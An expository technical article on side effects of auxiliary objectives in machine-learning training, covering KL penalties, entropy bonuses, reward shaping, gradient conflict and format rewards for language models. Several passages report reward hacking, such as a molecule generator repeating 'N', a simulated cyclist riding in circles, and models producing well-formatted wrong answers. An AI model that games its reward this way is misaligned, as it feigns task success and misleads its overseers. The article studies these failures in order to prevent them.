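# Side effects of auxiliary objectives in machine learning

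## What auxiliary objectives are and which training failures they fix

Machine-learning systems learn by adjusting a large set of numerical parameters so that one number, the loss, goes down, or so that another, the reward, goes up. The loss or reward that states the task is the main objective. An auxiliary objective is a further term that developers add because training on the main objective alone goes wrong in some known way. In the simplest case:

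total loss = main loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The coefficient λ sets how much the auxiliary loss counts relative to the main loss. With λ = 0.1, a parameter change that lowers the auxiliary loss by 0.2 lowers the total as long as it raises the main loss by less than 0.02. Echchahed and Castro (2025), in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the general form, a sum over several auxiliary losses, each with its own λ. They reserve "auxiliary task" for extra predictions that need their own parameters, and use "auxiliary loss" for anything trained alongside the main objective. The wider sense applies here. When training maximises a reward instead of minimising a loss, developers add bonuses and subtract penalties.

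The optimizer minimizes the sum of the main loss and the added term. Any change that lowers the added term more than it raises the main loss will therefore lower the total, even if it doesn't fix the failure that led the developers to add the term.

### Policy, reward, entropy and KL divergence

Many auxiliary objectives come from reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts to collect more of it. The system's policy gives the probability of each action in a given situation. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) describes a language model as a policy, where the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Suppose there are only four tokens, and the policy gives A a probability of 0.7 and B, C and D 0.1 each. If A earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing, the expected reward is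 0.7.

Entropy, H = −Σ p ln p summed over the actions, measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The four-token policy has an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A policy that always picks A has an entropy of zero, and one that picks all four tokens equally often has 1.39, the maximum for four tokens. An entropy bonus adds λH to the reward.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another: KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π ln(π/ρ). It is zero when the two are identical. If a reference policy ρ gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the policy π gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.37 nats. Swapping π and ρ gives 0.51, so the order matters. A KL penalty subtracts β times the divergence from the reward. If the reference is uniform, the divergence equals the maximum entropy minus the policy's entropy, so an entropy bonus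 amounts to a KL penalty with that reference.

### RLHF, RLVR and representations

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, a second network, the reward model, learns the reward from people's judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, in a version with 774 million parameters. They showed labellers four continuations of a passage and asked for the best one. They then trained a reward model r to score the chosen continuation highest, and trained the language model by reinforcement learning on a modified reward:

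R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β ln [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y the continuation, π the model in training and ρ the original model, which stays fixed. The second part, averaged over continuations from π, is β times the KL divergence. For cheerful continuations of 24 tokens, the target divergence was 10 nats, or about 0.4 nats per token, close to the two-token example above.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for the later stages of language-model training, introduced the name. Its objective is the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of r, and it keeps the KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) lists unit tests for code and exact-match answers in mathematics among the typical checks. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give the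 example of a function that extracts the final answer from a marked box in the model's solution and returns 1 if it matches the known answer. Some developers omit the KL penalty, and *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites the GLM-4.5 and Olmo teams as recent examples.

A representation is the set of internal activations by which a network encodes its input. The game-playing agent in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) takes in an 84 × 84 colour image, which is 21,168 numbers, and its visual layers reduce this to 256. Training determines which information those 256 numbers encode. Echchahed and Castro give the example of a self-driving car, which needs the positions of other vehicles and the state of the traffic lights but not the colour of the buildings.

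### Constraints, architectures and changes to the reward

Auxiliary objectives are not always clearly distinct from other remedies for training failures. A hard constraint rules out an outcome regardless of its reward, whereas an auxiliary term only penalizes it, so a large enough gain on the main objective can outweigh the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues write of a "KL constraint", but their formula is a penalty. Runs with the same penalty coefficient β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so in some experiments they used a controller that raised β when the divergence was above a target and lowered it when below, by at most 2 per cent per update. A penalty adjusted in this way comes close to a constraint in practice, although the policy can still overshoot the target.

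A change of architecture alters what the network can compute, both during training and in use. An auxiliary term acts only during training, though its effect on the weights remains. Auxiliary tasks are a mixed case because they need extra output layers, but these can be discarded after training. For example, the reward predictor in Jaderberg and colleagues' agent serves only to shape the features it shares with the policy.

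Changing the task reward corrects how the task is specified. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a network to write molecules as strings of characters and noticed that it could exploit the reward by producing the molecule "N" repeatedly, or an unrealistic chain of carbon atoms. They added penalties for strings that were shorter, or had longer runs of carbon, than any in the training data. These penalties help define a good molecule, whereas the KL term in the same system measures only the distance from the pretrained model.

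An auxiliary term can also help define the task. Ziegler and colleagues describe the KL term as an important part of the task definition in their style experiments, where labellers judged style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Coherence was therefore an intended effect of the term, not a side effect.

### Five failures and their usual remedies

The table lists five common training failures and the term developers add to address each one. The experts in the fourth row are many parallel sub-networks inside a larger model, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. A dead unit is one that outputs zero on every input.

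| Training failure | Term added | What the term does |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of exploration | Entropy bonus | Rewards spreading probability over many actions |
| Drift from the starting model | KL penalty | Charges for distance from a reference policy |
| Weak learning signal from sparse reward | Reconstruction loss | Trains the representation to reproduce the input |
| Unused experts | Load-balancing loss | Charges for uneven use of the experts |
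| Dead units | Revival loss | Gives inactive units a training signal |

Exploration fails because reinforcement learning can strengthen only the actions that the policy tries. If the policy never tries the best action, training keeps strengthening the best of those it does try. Shen gives the example of a language model stuck on the correct format with incorrect results. When reward is sparse, an agent rarely reaches a goal, so it rarely gets information about which features of the image matter, while a reconstruction loss supplies a signal on every frame. Unused experts and dead units tend to stay that way because a part of the network that doesn't contribute to the output receives little or no gradient to improve it.

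Drift is easiest to see in samples. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model for positive sentiment without the KL penalty, and it produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Replacing the penalty with an entropy bonus also produced gibberish, so the two remedies are evidently not interchangeable, even though both discourage a policy from putting all its probability in one place. Jaques and colleagues measured the same failure in music. When they trained a melody model only on rules of music theory, the original network assigned its notes an average probability of about 0.026, about what it would assign to notes chosen at random from the 38 possible actions.

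### Early history

Entropy terms date back at least to Williams and Peng's *Function Optimization using Connectionist Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (1991), which compared several simple learning algorithms on optimisation problems. A variant with an entropy-maximisation strategy did especially well on the more hierarchically organised tasks. Shen credits Williams and Peng with introducing entropy-regularised reinforcement learning, which later became common in games and robotics.

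By 2016 the entropy term was standard. Jaderberg and colleagues built on the A3C algorithm, whose loss already included one, and added three auxiliary losses, each with its own coefficient. Pixel control trained additional policies to change regions of the image as much as possible, reward prediction trained the network to predict the next reward, and value replay further trained the agent's estimate of future reward on stored experience. On 13 levels of the three-dimensional game Labyrinth, the average score rose from 54 to 87 per cent of an expert human's.

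The KL penalty came to sequence generation from control theory. Jaques and colleagues kept a fixed copy of a recurrent network trained on melodies and penalised the new policy for departing from it. They also applied the method to molecules. Their penalty contains an entropy term, so it also encourages varied output. Ziegler and colleagues followed that work and a 2019 successor on dialogue when they applied the penalty to GPT-2.

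### Three kinds of side effect

A side effect is any change an auxiliary objective causes other than the one it was added for. Some auxiliary terms change the optimum, meaning the solution that training would reach with unlimited time and data. In the earlier four-token example, with a reward of 1 for A and an entropy bonus with λ = 0.5, a policy that always chooses A scores 1.00. The best possible policy scores 1.17 and chooses A with a probability of only 0.71. Longer training will not remove the 29 per cent error rate, because this policy is optimal for the reward and bonus combined.

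Other terms leave the best policy unchanged but alter the path of learning, and with it the representation. Jaderberg and colleagues designed reward prediction this way. They trained the predictor on a skewed sample, half of it leading up to a reward, which was acceptable because the skew could reach the policy only through the shared features. Features do affect behaviour, however. *Dealing with Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) suggests that too much weight on pixel control might lead an agent to seek out states full of random change. That is a conjecture, but Jaderberg and colleagues did measure a drawback of another term. Adding pixel reconstruction to A3C sped up early learning but lowered the final scores in their maze tests. A network with ample capacity could presumably reconstruct the image and still play as well as before. One whose representation has only 256 numbers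 may have to do one task less well to do the other better, and then the distinction between changing the path of learning and changing the optimum becomes a matter of degree.

A reported measure can also change when the thing it stands for does not, which makes the change a measurement artifact. Suppose researchers count a unit as dead if it has not activated for a million inputs. A revival loss that made every such unit activate weakly once within that many inputs would bring the count to zero, but the network might do its task no better.

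Each case needs different evidence. Algebra is often enough to show that an auxiliary term changes the optimum. Showing that the term changes the path of training requires runs with and without it. Showing that an apparent effect is a measurement artifact requires a second measure that the term does not act on.

### Goodhart's law and diagnostics

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, describes how a measure can become unreliable when it is used as a target. Goodhart remarked in 1975 that any observed statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes", as quoted by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, attribute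 this wording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

In early RLHF experiments on summarisation by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred the model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96 per cent of the time, but the model was copying whole sentences from the source in 71 per cent of cases. The researchers suspected that labellers were checking for copying as a quick test of accuracy, and concluded that the labellers were applying a different standard of quality from the one the model was meant to learn.

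Auxiliary terms can also make diagnostics less reliable. Researchers watch entropy, KL divergence or the share of dead units to see whether training is healthy, but auxiliary terms directly push on these quantities. High entropy is a fair sign that a policy is still exploring, unless training includes an entropy bonus. Entropy may then be high only because training rewards it, and researchers can't tell from its value whether the policy is exploring usefully or scattering probability over nonsense. Manheim and Garrabrant call the extreme case metric manipulation, in which someone sets the measure directly and affects nothing else, as when a teacher alters grades.

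Training on an imperfect measure can still improve the goal it stands for. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the gap between measure and goal, and study what happens to G as selection for high M gets stricter. In what they call the benign case, G and ξ are normally distributed and G varies more than ξ. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between M and G among the selected cases shrinks to zero, but G keeps rising. If G and ξ are independent and G has four times the variance, about four-fifths of each further gain in M is a gain in G. In their strong case, ξ has a heavy tail, meaning extreme values are fairly common, and tends to be large where G is small. Stricter selection then drives G towards its minimum. Which case applies depends on the distribution of ξ, but they point out that in real settings we have access to neither G nor ξ.

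## When an added term changes what training aims at

Researchers can often calculate how far an added term shifts the optimum. Take a model with a single parameter θ and a main loss of (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1. Adding a penalty on the size of the parameter gives:

total loss = (θ − 1)² + λθ²

The derivative, 2(θ − 1) + 2λθ, is zero at θ = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0.1, the minimum is at θ ≈ 0.909. Practitioners call this penalty weight decay and apply it to networks with billions of parameters.

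A constraint can affect training differently from a penalty. Suppose developers forbid any θ whose square exceeds 4. The minimum stays at 1, which already satisfies the rule, so the constraint is said not to bind. If they tighten the limit to 0.81, the best permitted value is 0.9, which a penalty with λ = 0.11 would also produce. A binding constraint and a penalty can therefore give the same solution. But a constraint that does not bind leaves the optimum unchanged, while a penalty with a fixed coefficient still shifts it, even if the model was already acceptable. For smooth losses like these, a penalty causes no shift only if it is flat at the main loss's optimum.

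### Potential-based shaping

Reinforcement learning has an important exception. Developers often add a shaping reward F for moving from a state s to the next state s′, to guide an agent that rarely reaches its goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that the added reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged if it has the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

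The potential Φ assigns a number to each state. The discount factor γ, at most 1, shrinks the value of a reward for every step of delay. Over three steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The terms in Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After N steps the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever path the agent took. The agent cannot change Φ(s₀), and if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows.

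A bonus without this form can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent starts two steps from a goal worth 1, with γ = 0.99, and a developer adds 0.1 for each step towards the goal but no penalty for stepping back. Walking straight there earns about 1.19, of which 0.2 is bonus. Stepping forward and back forever earns 0.1 on every second step, a total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 5.0, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

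Now let Φ be −0.1 times the distance to the goal. The first step forward earns 0.101, and stepping back loses 0.098. The discounted shaping rewards total 0.2 both over an endless loop and on the direct route, so the two differ only in the reward for reaching the goal. Looping has occurred in practice. Klassen's lecture slides (2016) quote a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

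When episodes end, potential-based shaping needs a further condition to preserve the optimal policy. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two exits, one worth 0 and one worth 100, whose potentials are 1,000 and 10. Entering the first brings a shaped reward of 1000γ and entering the second brings 100 + 10γ, so the worthless exit pays more whenever γ is above about 0.1. This happens because shaping leaves a term γᴺΦ(s_N) in the return, and the agent's actions determine the state s_N where the episode ends. Grześ proposes setting the potential to zero at whatever state ends an episode, including a state where a time limit cuts it off. Without discounting, the theorem also requires that every policy eventually reaches an end state.

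The guarantee also extends to near-optimal policies, which matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal one. Klassen points out that shaping lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount, Φ(s), so near-optimal policies remain near-optimal. Shaping does change the course of learning. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) proved that, for several standard algorithms, a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential.

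Ng, Harada and Russell also showed that the potential-based form is necessary. Any other added reward can make the best policy worse at the original task unless developers know more about the environment, although rescaling the whole reward by a positive factor is harmless. Most auxiliary objectives in this field do not have the potential-based form. An entropy bonus depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it can trap an agent in states with many options. A reward for the format of a finished answer amounts to a non-zero potential at the final state, which is the case Grześ warns about.

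### Gradient conflict

An auxiliary term can also interfere with training well before it nears the optimum. The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises with each parameter, and training steps in the opposite direction. Suppose the main loss has gradient g = (3, 1) and the auxiliary loss has gradient a = (−2, 2). Their dot product is −6 + 2 = −4, which is negative, so a small step that lowers one loss along its own gradient raises the other. If the auxiliary loss is added with weight λ, training steps against g + λa, and a small step lowers the main loss in proportion to g · (g + λa) = 10 − 4λ. The main loss therefore falls at 60 per cent of its normal speed when λ = 1 and rises when λ is above 2.5.

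The main gradient shrinks as training approaches the main optimum, but the auxiliary gradient may not. If g has shrunk to (0.3, 0.1) and a is unchanged, the expression becomes 0.1 − 0.4λ, and any λ above 0.25 makes the main loss worse. So the same coefficient can be harmless early in training and harmful later.

Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018), in *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, proposed a simple rule for this. At each step, the rule applies the auxiliary gradient only if the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is not negative. The cosine is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, which is −0.45 for the vectors above. Their example has a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses push θ upwards and the cosine is 1. At θ = 5, they push in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. Training on the plain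 sum would stop at 5, but under the rule it continues to 10. They proved that, with small enough steps, the rule converges to a local minimum of the main loss, but they did not prove that it gets there any faster.

In experiments by Du and colleagues, the rule of adding the auxiliary signal only when the gradients agree helped most when that signal was right in some situations and wrong in others. They trained a teacher agent in small grid worlds with rewards of 5 and 10, removed the 10s, and trained a new agent with the teacher's choices as an auxiliary signal. Averaged over 1,000 such worlds, an agent learning from reward alone scored slightly above 1 after 10,000 steps. Adding the teacher's signal throughout gave about 1, and adding it only when the gradients agreed gave about 3. But when the teacher was perfect, adding its signal throughout did better, because noise in the gradients led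 the rule to discard useful guidance. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could also reject a step that raises the main loss now but builds a representation that lowers it later, although they did not see this happen. Load-balancing losses in models with many experts also produce gradients that conflict with those of the main loss.

Another approach is to train on the two objectives at different times. *Phasic Policy Gradient* (Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) alternates two phases. In the first, the policy network learns from reward while a separate network learns the value function, an estimate of future reward. In the second, the policy network also learns to predict future reward, which improves its features, while a KL term penalises any change in its action probabilities. The method needed fewer samples than a well-tuned version of PPO, a standard algorithm, on nearly all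 of the 16 video games in the Procgen benchmark.

Training the auxiliary objective in separate phases reduced the interference but did not end it. Performance suffered when the auxiliary phases came too often, and Cobbe and colleagues conjecture that each one still disturbs the policy. Some of the gain probably came from training the value function for more passes over the same data, which the split also allowed. The policy phase still included an entropy bonus, which changes which policy is best. Scheduling can protect a policy from an auxiliary loss meant only to improve its features, but it does not prevent that kind of change.

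### Reducing the coefficient to zero

Developers often lower λ during training, a practice called annealing. In the one-parameter example, this removes the side effect completely, because the minimum at 1/(1 + λ) returns to 1 as λ goes to zero and θ can follow it. But that example has only one valley. Neural networks have non-convex losses with many valleys, so the added term can lead training into one it would not otherwise have entered, and training can stay there after λ is lowered.

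An auxiliary term can affect where training ends even after it is removed. Let the main loss be (θ² − 1)² + 0.1(θ − 1)². It has a minimum at θ = 1, where the loss is zero, and a worse local minimum near θ = −0.95, where the loss is about 0.39. Gradient descent in small steps from θ = 0.5 reaches the better minimum. If developers first add (θ + 1)² with weight λ = 1, training from the same point moves left and settles near θ = −0.96. When they then reduce λ to zero, however slowly, θ moves only to about −0.95 and stays at the worse minimum of the original loss.

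Some evidence suggests that real networks behave this way. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) found in *Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* that weight decay and data augmentation affect the early dynamics of learning but matter little near convergence. If other auxiliary terms are similar, switching one off late in training would preserve most of its benefit and side effects.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* includes a more direct comparison. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter language model to summarise Reddit posts under a KL penalty, which they relaxed in two ways. They either divided the penalty coefficient β by 2, then 3 and so on at set intervals, or kept β fixed and periodically replaced the reference policy with the current one. The two procedures have the same optimal policy if each stage runs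 to convergence, but in practice they produced different models. Lowering β gave better results than leaving the penalty unchanged, and replacing the reference gave better results still, as measured by a stronger reward model that stood in for human preferences.

### A format reward on school mathematics

In RLVR, developers often reward a model for putting its answer inside the expected tags or box, so that a program can find it. This format reward should be fairly safe. A correct answer in the right format earns the maximum of both rewards, so for a model that can produce such answers, the best policy still answers correctly. Any trouble would have to come from limited capacity or from the course of training. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes how the course of training could cause trouble. A model that cannot yet solve the problems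 cannot earn the correctness reward, but it can easily learn the format, so it produces confident, well-formatted wrong answers.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* tests something close to this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models with a correctness reward of up to 2 and four format rewards worth up to 3 in total. They compared training without regularisation, with a KL penalty, and with gradient regularisation, which favours flat regions of the reward. They propose gradient regularisation as a substitute for the KL penalty. The table gives accuracy on test problems, with means and standard deviations over three random seeds for the smaller model.

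| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No regularisation | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2 ± 1.2% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2 ± 1.0% | 75.7% |

The unregularised 0.5-billion-parameter model earned more format reward than the gradient-regularised one, but its final accuracy was four points lower. The researchers attribute the gap to excessive focus on the easier reward. All three methods still produced models far more accurate than the starting model, though much of that improvement may have come from learning the format, since the grader expects answers in a particular layout.

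The attribution is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers report no run without the format reward, so its effect isn't isolated. Gradient regularisation also improved scores by about three points on MATH, a harder benchmark, where they attribute the gap to neglect of difficult questions. The learning rates differed too, at 5 × 10⁻⁶ with gradient regularisation and 3 × 10⁻⁶ without, although the researchers tried both values for the unregularised runs. Because 3 points were available for format and 2 for correctness, the result provides little evidence about small coefficients.

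*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which describes an agent for searching medical information, has a better-designed comparison. When the developers added a small format score to every answer, the format score rose steadily, but correctness fluctuated with no clear trend. When they gave the format score only for correct answers, both rose. The evidence is a single set of training curves, but the runs differ only in the reward rule. A larger format reward caused a different problem in *FrameThinker* (2025), a system that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames. Each request risked a formatting error, and the model learned to guess an answer without requesting frames. Its developers dropped the format reward, since a malformed request already ended the attempt and lost the accuracy reward.

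Some evidence also favours format rewards, at least early on. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports that training on format alone matched training on correctness for the first 15 steps, and attributes about 85 per cent of the early improvement to format. After that, the format-only model hardly improved, even by step 100. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that a format reward alone significantly improved a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model. A correctness reward did better by 7.4 points on 500 MATH problems, and when training used about 1,200 problems, it also fixed the format without a separate format reward. I think these results support rewarding format briefly, or only when the answer is right.

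### Does a small coefficient mean a small side effect?

Developers often defend an auxiliary term by pointing to its small coefficient, λ. This defence relies on four assumptions, each of which can fail: that a small λ makes the term a small part of the training signal, that a small part of the signal barely moves the optimum, that training ends near that optimum, and that a model near the old optimum behaves much as it would have without the term.

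A small λ can still give a strong training signal if the algorithm rescales rewards. GRPO, a common algorithm for language models, samples several answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. In *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, Gwak and Ritter (2026) trained a model with rewards of +1 for agreeing with the majority answer and −1 for disagreeing, plus an auxiliary adjustment of at most 0.05, with λ = 0.1. When all the answers in a group agree, only the adjustment varies. If four such answers have adjustments of 0.03, 0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, GRPO converts these to 1.16, 0.39, −0.39 and −1.16. Making λ ten times smaller would shrink both the adjustments and their standard deviation tenfold, so the result would be almost exactly the same.

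So a term that looks negligible can supply the entire reward signal for a prompt, even when every answer is wrong in the same way. Gwak and Ritter note that λ doesn't cancel when the answers disagree, and that the size of an update also depends on other parts of the algorithm. The strong influence wasn't harmful in their case, as the better of their two auxiliary scores raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by 2.08 points. (The GSM8K runs used a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so this mechanism cannot explain their results.) *GDPO* (2026) also shows how much normalisation matters. With correctness and format rewards for tool use, standard GRPO produced the correct format 76 per cent of the time. The figure was zero without division by the standard deviation, and 81 per cent when each reward was normalised separately.

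A weak added term can still move the optimum far if the main objective is nearly flat. If the main loss in the opening example were 0.01(θ − 1)² instead of (θ − 1)², the same penalty with λ = 0.1 would move the minimum from 1 to 0.09. The optimum can also jump when the choice is between distinct courses of action. For the agent two steps from its goal, the best policy is to walk there if the bonus is below about 0.02 per step and to loop forever if it is above that. With γ = 0.999, the threshold falls to about 0.002.

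Part of the argument still holds, because the main loss at the new optimum exceeds its minimum by at most λ times the range of the auxiliary loss. This bound is useful when the range is small. It is much weaker for a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly, because the relevant range is then that of the total bonus over the whole episode.

The guarantee also doesn't cover models that stop short of the optimum. In *QuarkMedSearch*, format was a small fraction of the reward, and an ideal agent would have earned full scores for both format and correctness. Yet correctness did not improve steadily until the developers changed the rule.

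Finally, a model can score just as well on the main objective and still behave differently. If two policies earn equal main reward, the auxiliary term determines which one training favors at any λ above zero. Gwak and Ritter examined this kind of choice by using their two auxiliary scores to pick among solutions that all reached the correct answer. A separate language model then graded the reasoning without knowing how each solution had been picked. For the smaller of two models, solutions picked for the model's confidence beat randomly picked ones by a net 13.2 percentage points, while those picked for the pattern of entropy across the solution lost to randomly picked ones by a net 7.7 points. Yet the entropy score was the one that gave the 2.08-point gain in training.

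## Entropy bonuses and the policies they favour

Developers usually add an entropy bonus to keep a policy exploring, and it is natural to assume that exploration is all it affects. But the bonus is part of the objective, so training also rewards randomness in the finished policy. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes this explicit. It looks for the policy π that maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ) ]

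This is the expected discounted reward plus α times the policy's entropy in each state the agent visits, discounted in the same way.

### The softmax optimum

Take a single decision in which action a has value Q(a). The best policy maximises Σ π(a)Q(a) + αH(π). At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another must leave the total unchanged, which requires Q(a) − α ln π(a) to be the same for every action. Solving for π gives

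π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(Q(b)/α) over all actions b

This is a softmax distribution, in which an action worth d more than another is exp(d/α) times as likely. In the earlier four-token example, d is 1 and the coefficient α is 0.5, so A is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as each other token, which gives it a probability of 0.71. The policy's total score, including the bonus, is α ln Z, which researchers call the soft value of the state.

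In a task with many steps, the value of an action depends on what follows, and algorithms differ in whether that value includes later entropy. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular algorithm for robot control, uses a full bonus, so an action gains value if it leads to states where the policy can act randomly without losing much reward. Developers who add entropy to PPO or GRPO usually use a local bonus. They compute the value of each action from reward alone and separately increase the policy's entropy in each state the agent visits.

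### Randomness for exploration and randomness as a goal

An agent needs randomness for exploration only while it is collecting experience in training. DDPG, a control algorithm, learns a policy that always picks the same action in the same state. Developers add noise to those actions during training and switch it off afterwards. The noise is not in the objective, so it doesn't change which policy is optimal, whereas an entropy bonus makes the optimal policy itself random.

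A developer could respond by having the deployed policy always take the most probable action. For a single decision this removes the side effect, because the softmax still gives the best action the highest probability. It may not work for a sequence of decisions, because a full bonus adds future entropy to the value of each action, which can change which action ranks highest.

Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, give a small example. An agent picks a number between −1 and 1. A negative number leads to a good state and any other number to a bad one. The agent then picks again from the same range. In the good state, a number within 0.1 of zero (a tenth of the range) gives a reward of 1, and any other number gives −20. In the bad state, every number gives −1. The best policy is to reach the good state and then pick a number within 0.1 of zero,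 for a reward of 1.

For continuous actions, the sums in the softmax formula become integrals. With α = 1 and no discounting, the soft values are

good state: ln(0.2e + 1.8e⁻²⁰) ≈ ln(0.2e) ≈ −0.61

bad state: ln(2/e) ≈ −0.31

The bad state has the higher soft value because the agent can choose any number there. A policy that spreads its choices evenly over a range of width w has entropy ln w, which is 0.69 for the whole range and −1.61 for the narrow target. This difference of 2.30 is larger than the difference of 2 in reward, so the optimal policy under the bonus goes to the bad state about 58 per cent of the time and earns −0.15 on average. If the deployed agent took only its most probable actions, it would always go to the bad state and earn −1.

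The result was more lopsided when Zhang and colleagues trained SAC on this problem with γ = 0.99. SAC represented the policy as a squashed bell curve, which is a poor fit for a narrow target with sharp edges. The soft values were about −1.70 for choosing the good state and −0.49 for choosing the bad one, and SAC's policy went to the bad state in almost every attempt. PPO, trained without an entropy bonus, learned the correct policy.

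The outcome depends on the coefficient α and the kind of bonus. The full bonus favours the bad state only if α exceeds 2/ln 10, or about 0.87. With a local bonus and α = 1, the policy would compare rewards of 1 and −1 at the first step and choose the good state 88 per cent of the time. With a full bonus, reducing α does not prevent the problem in general. Zhang and colleagues show that for any positive α, the bad state can have a reward low enough that an ordinary learner avoids it but high enough that the regularised optimum favours it.

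### The bifurcation theorem

Zhang and colleagues turn the example into a general construction. Take any task with continuous actions and any state s in it. Between s and each state that can follow it, a designer inserts a new state with its own range of actions. Part of that range, of width w₁, leads on to the original next state. The rest, of width w₂, ends the episode with a fixed reward. If continuing is worth Q₁ and ending is worth Q₂, the inserted state has a soft value of

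α ln( w₁ exp(Q₁/α) + w₂ exp(Q₂/α) )

The designer can set this soft value to any size by adjusting the widths and the final reward. The regularised policy at s depends on the soft values of the states that follow, so the designer can make any policy at s optimal under the regularised objective, including the worst one. A small reward for continuing offsets the extra step of discounting and preserves the ordinary optimal policy. Doing this at every state produces a task in which the regularised optimal policy earns as little as the worst policy, while the ordinary optimal policy earns as much as before.

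Better exploration or longer training would not help in such a task, because the bad policy is optimal under the objective. However, the theorem only proves that such tasks exist. The designer chooses the inserted states to suit a particular α, and the proof does not show how often real tasks contain similar states.

### Vehicles, quadrotors and four-legged robots

Zhang and colleagues looked for this effect in simulated machines by comparing SAC, with a fixed entropy coefficient of 0.2, against PPO without an entropy bonus, using five random seeds. SAC did worse at keeping a fast vehicle on a curved track, flying a quadrotor along a path by setting each rotor's speed, and walking with a small four-legged robot. It learned well on a simplified model of the quadrotor but always failed on a realistic one. These tasks resemble the toy problem in that only a few actions keep the machine under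 control at critical moments. Once the machine is too far off course, all actions are about equally bad, so choosing at random does little further harm.

SAC and PPO differ in many ways besides the bonus, so the comparison alone doesn't identify the cause. The researchers therefore trained a second value network on the data SAC had collected, this time without the entropy bonus. In one critical state, where the vehicle was about to leave the track, the values with entropy favoured steering further off, while those without it favoured steering back and braking, as PPO had learned to do. The researchers then modified SAC to use the plain values wherever the two sets disagreed strongly, and it did better on both the vehicle and the quadrotor.

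The modified algorithm is the best evidence that the bonus contributed to the failures, since it left most of the rest of SAC unchanged. SAC with automatic tuning of α, a common alternative, did better on some of the difficult tasks but never beat PPO. Automatic tuning sets a single coefficient for all states, but the problem arises in the few that need precision.

### The case for entropy bonuses

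In three other tasks, SAC clearly beat PPO. In one, an agent had to get round a wall and was rewarded for any progress towards the goal behind it. PPO's policy headed for the wall and narrowed until it no longer explored the way round. SAC kept exploring other moves and got past the wall. In Hopper, where a one-legged robot learns to hop, the entropy term favoured leaning forward at a stage when the plain values favoured a more stable pose. Leaning was risky but led to better hopping later. The bonus distorted the values here too, but this helped the agent escape a poor local solution.

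A bonus can also make optimisation easier. A random policy's expected reward averages over many actions, which smooths out small dips that could trap a deterministic policy. Shen analyses this benefit theoretically for language models. If training stops where the gradient has size ε, the bound on the shortfall in reward is proportional to ε without a bonus. Adding a bonus introduces a bias, but makes part of the bound proportional to ε²/2λ, which shrinks much faster as ε falls.

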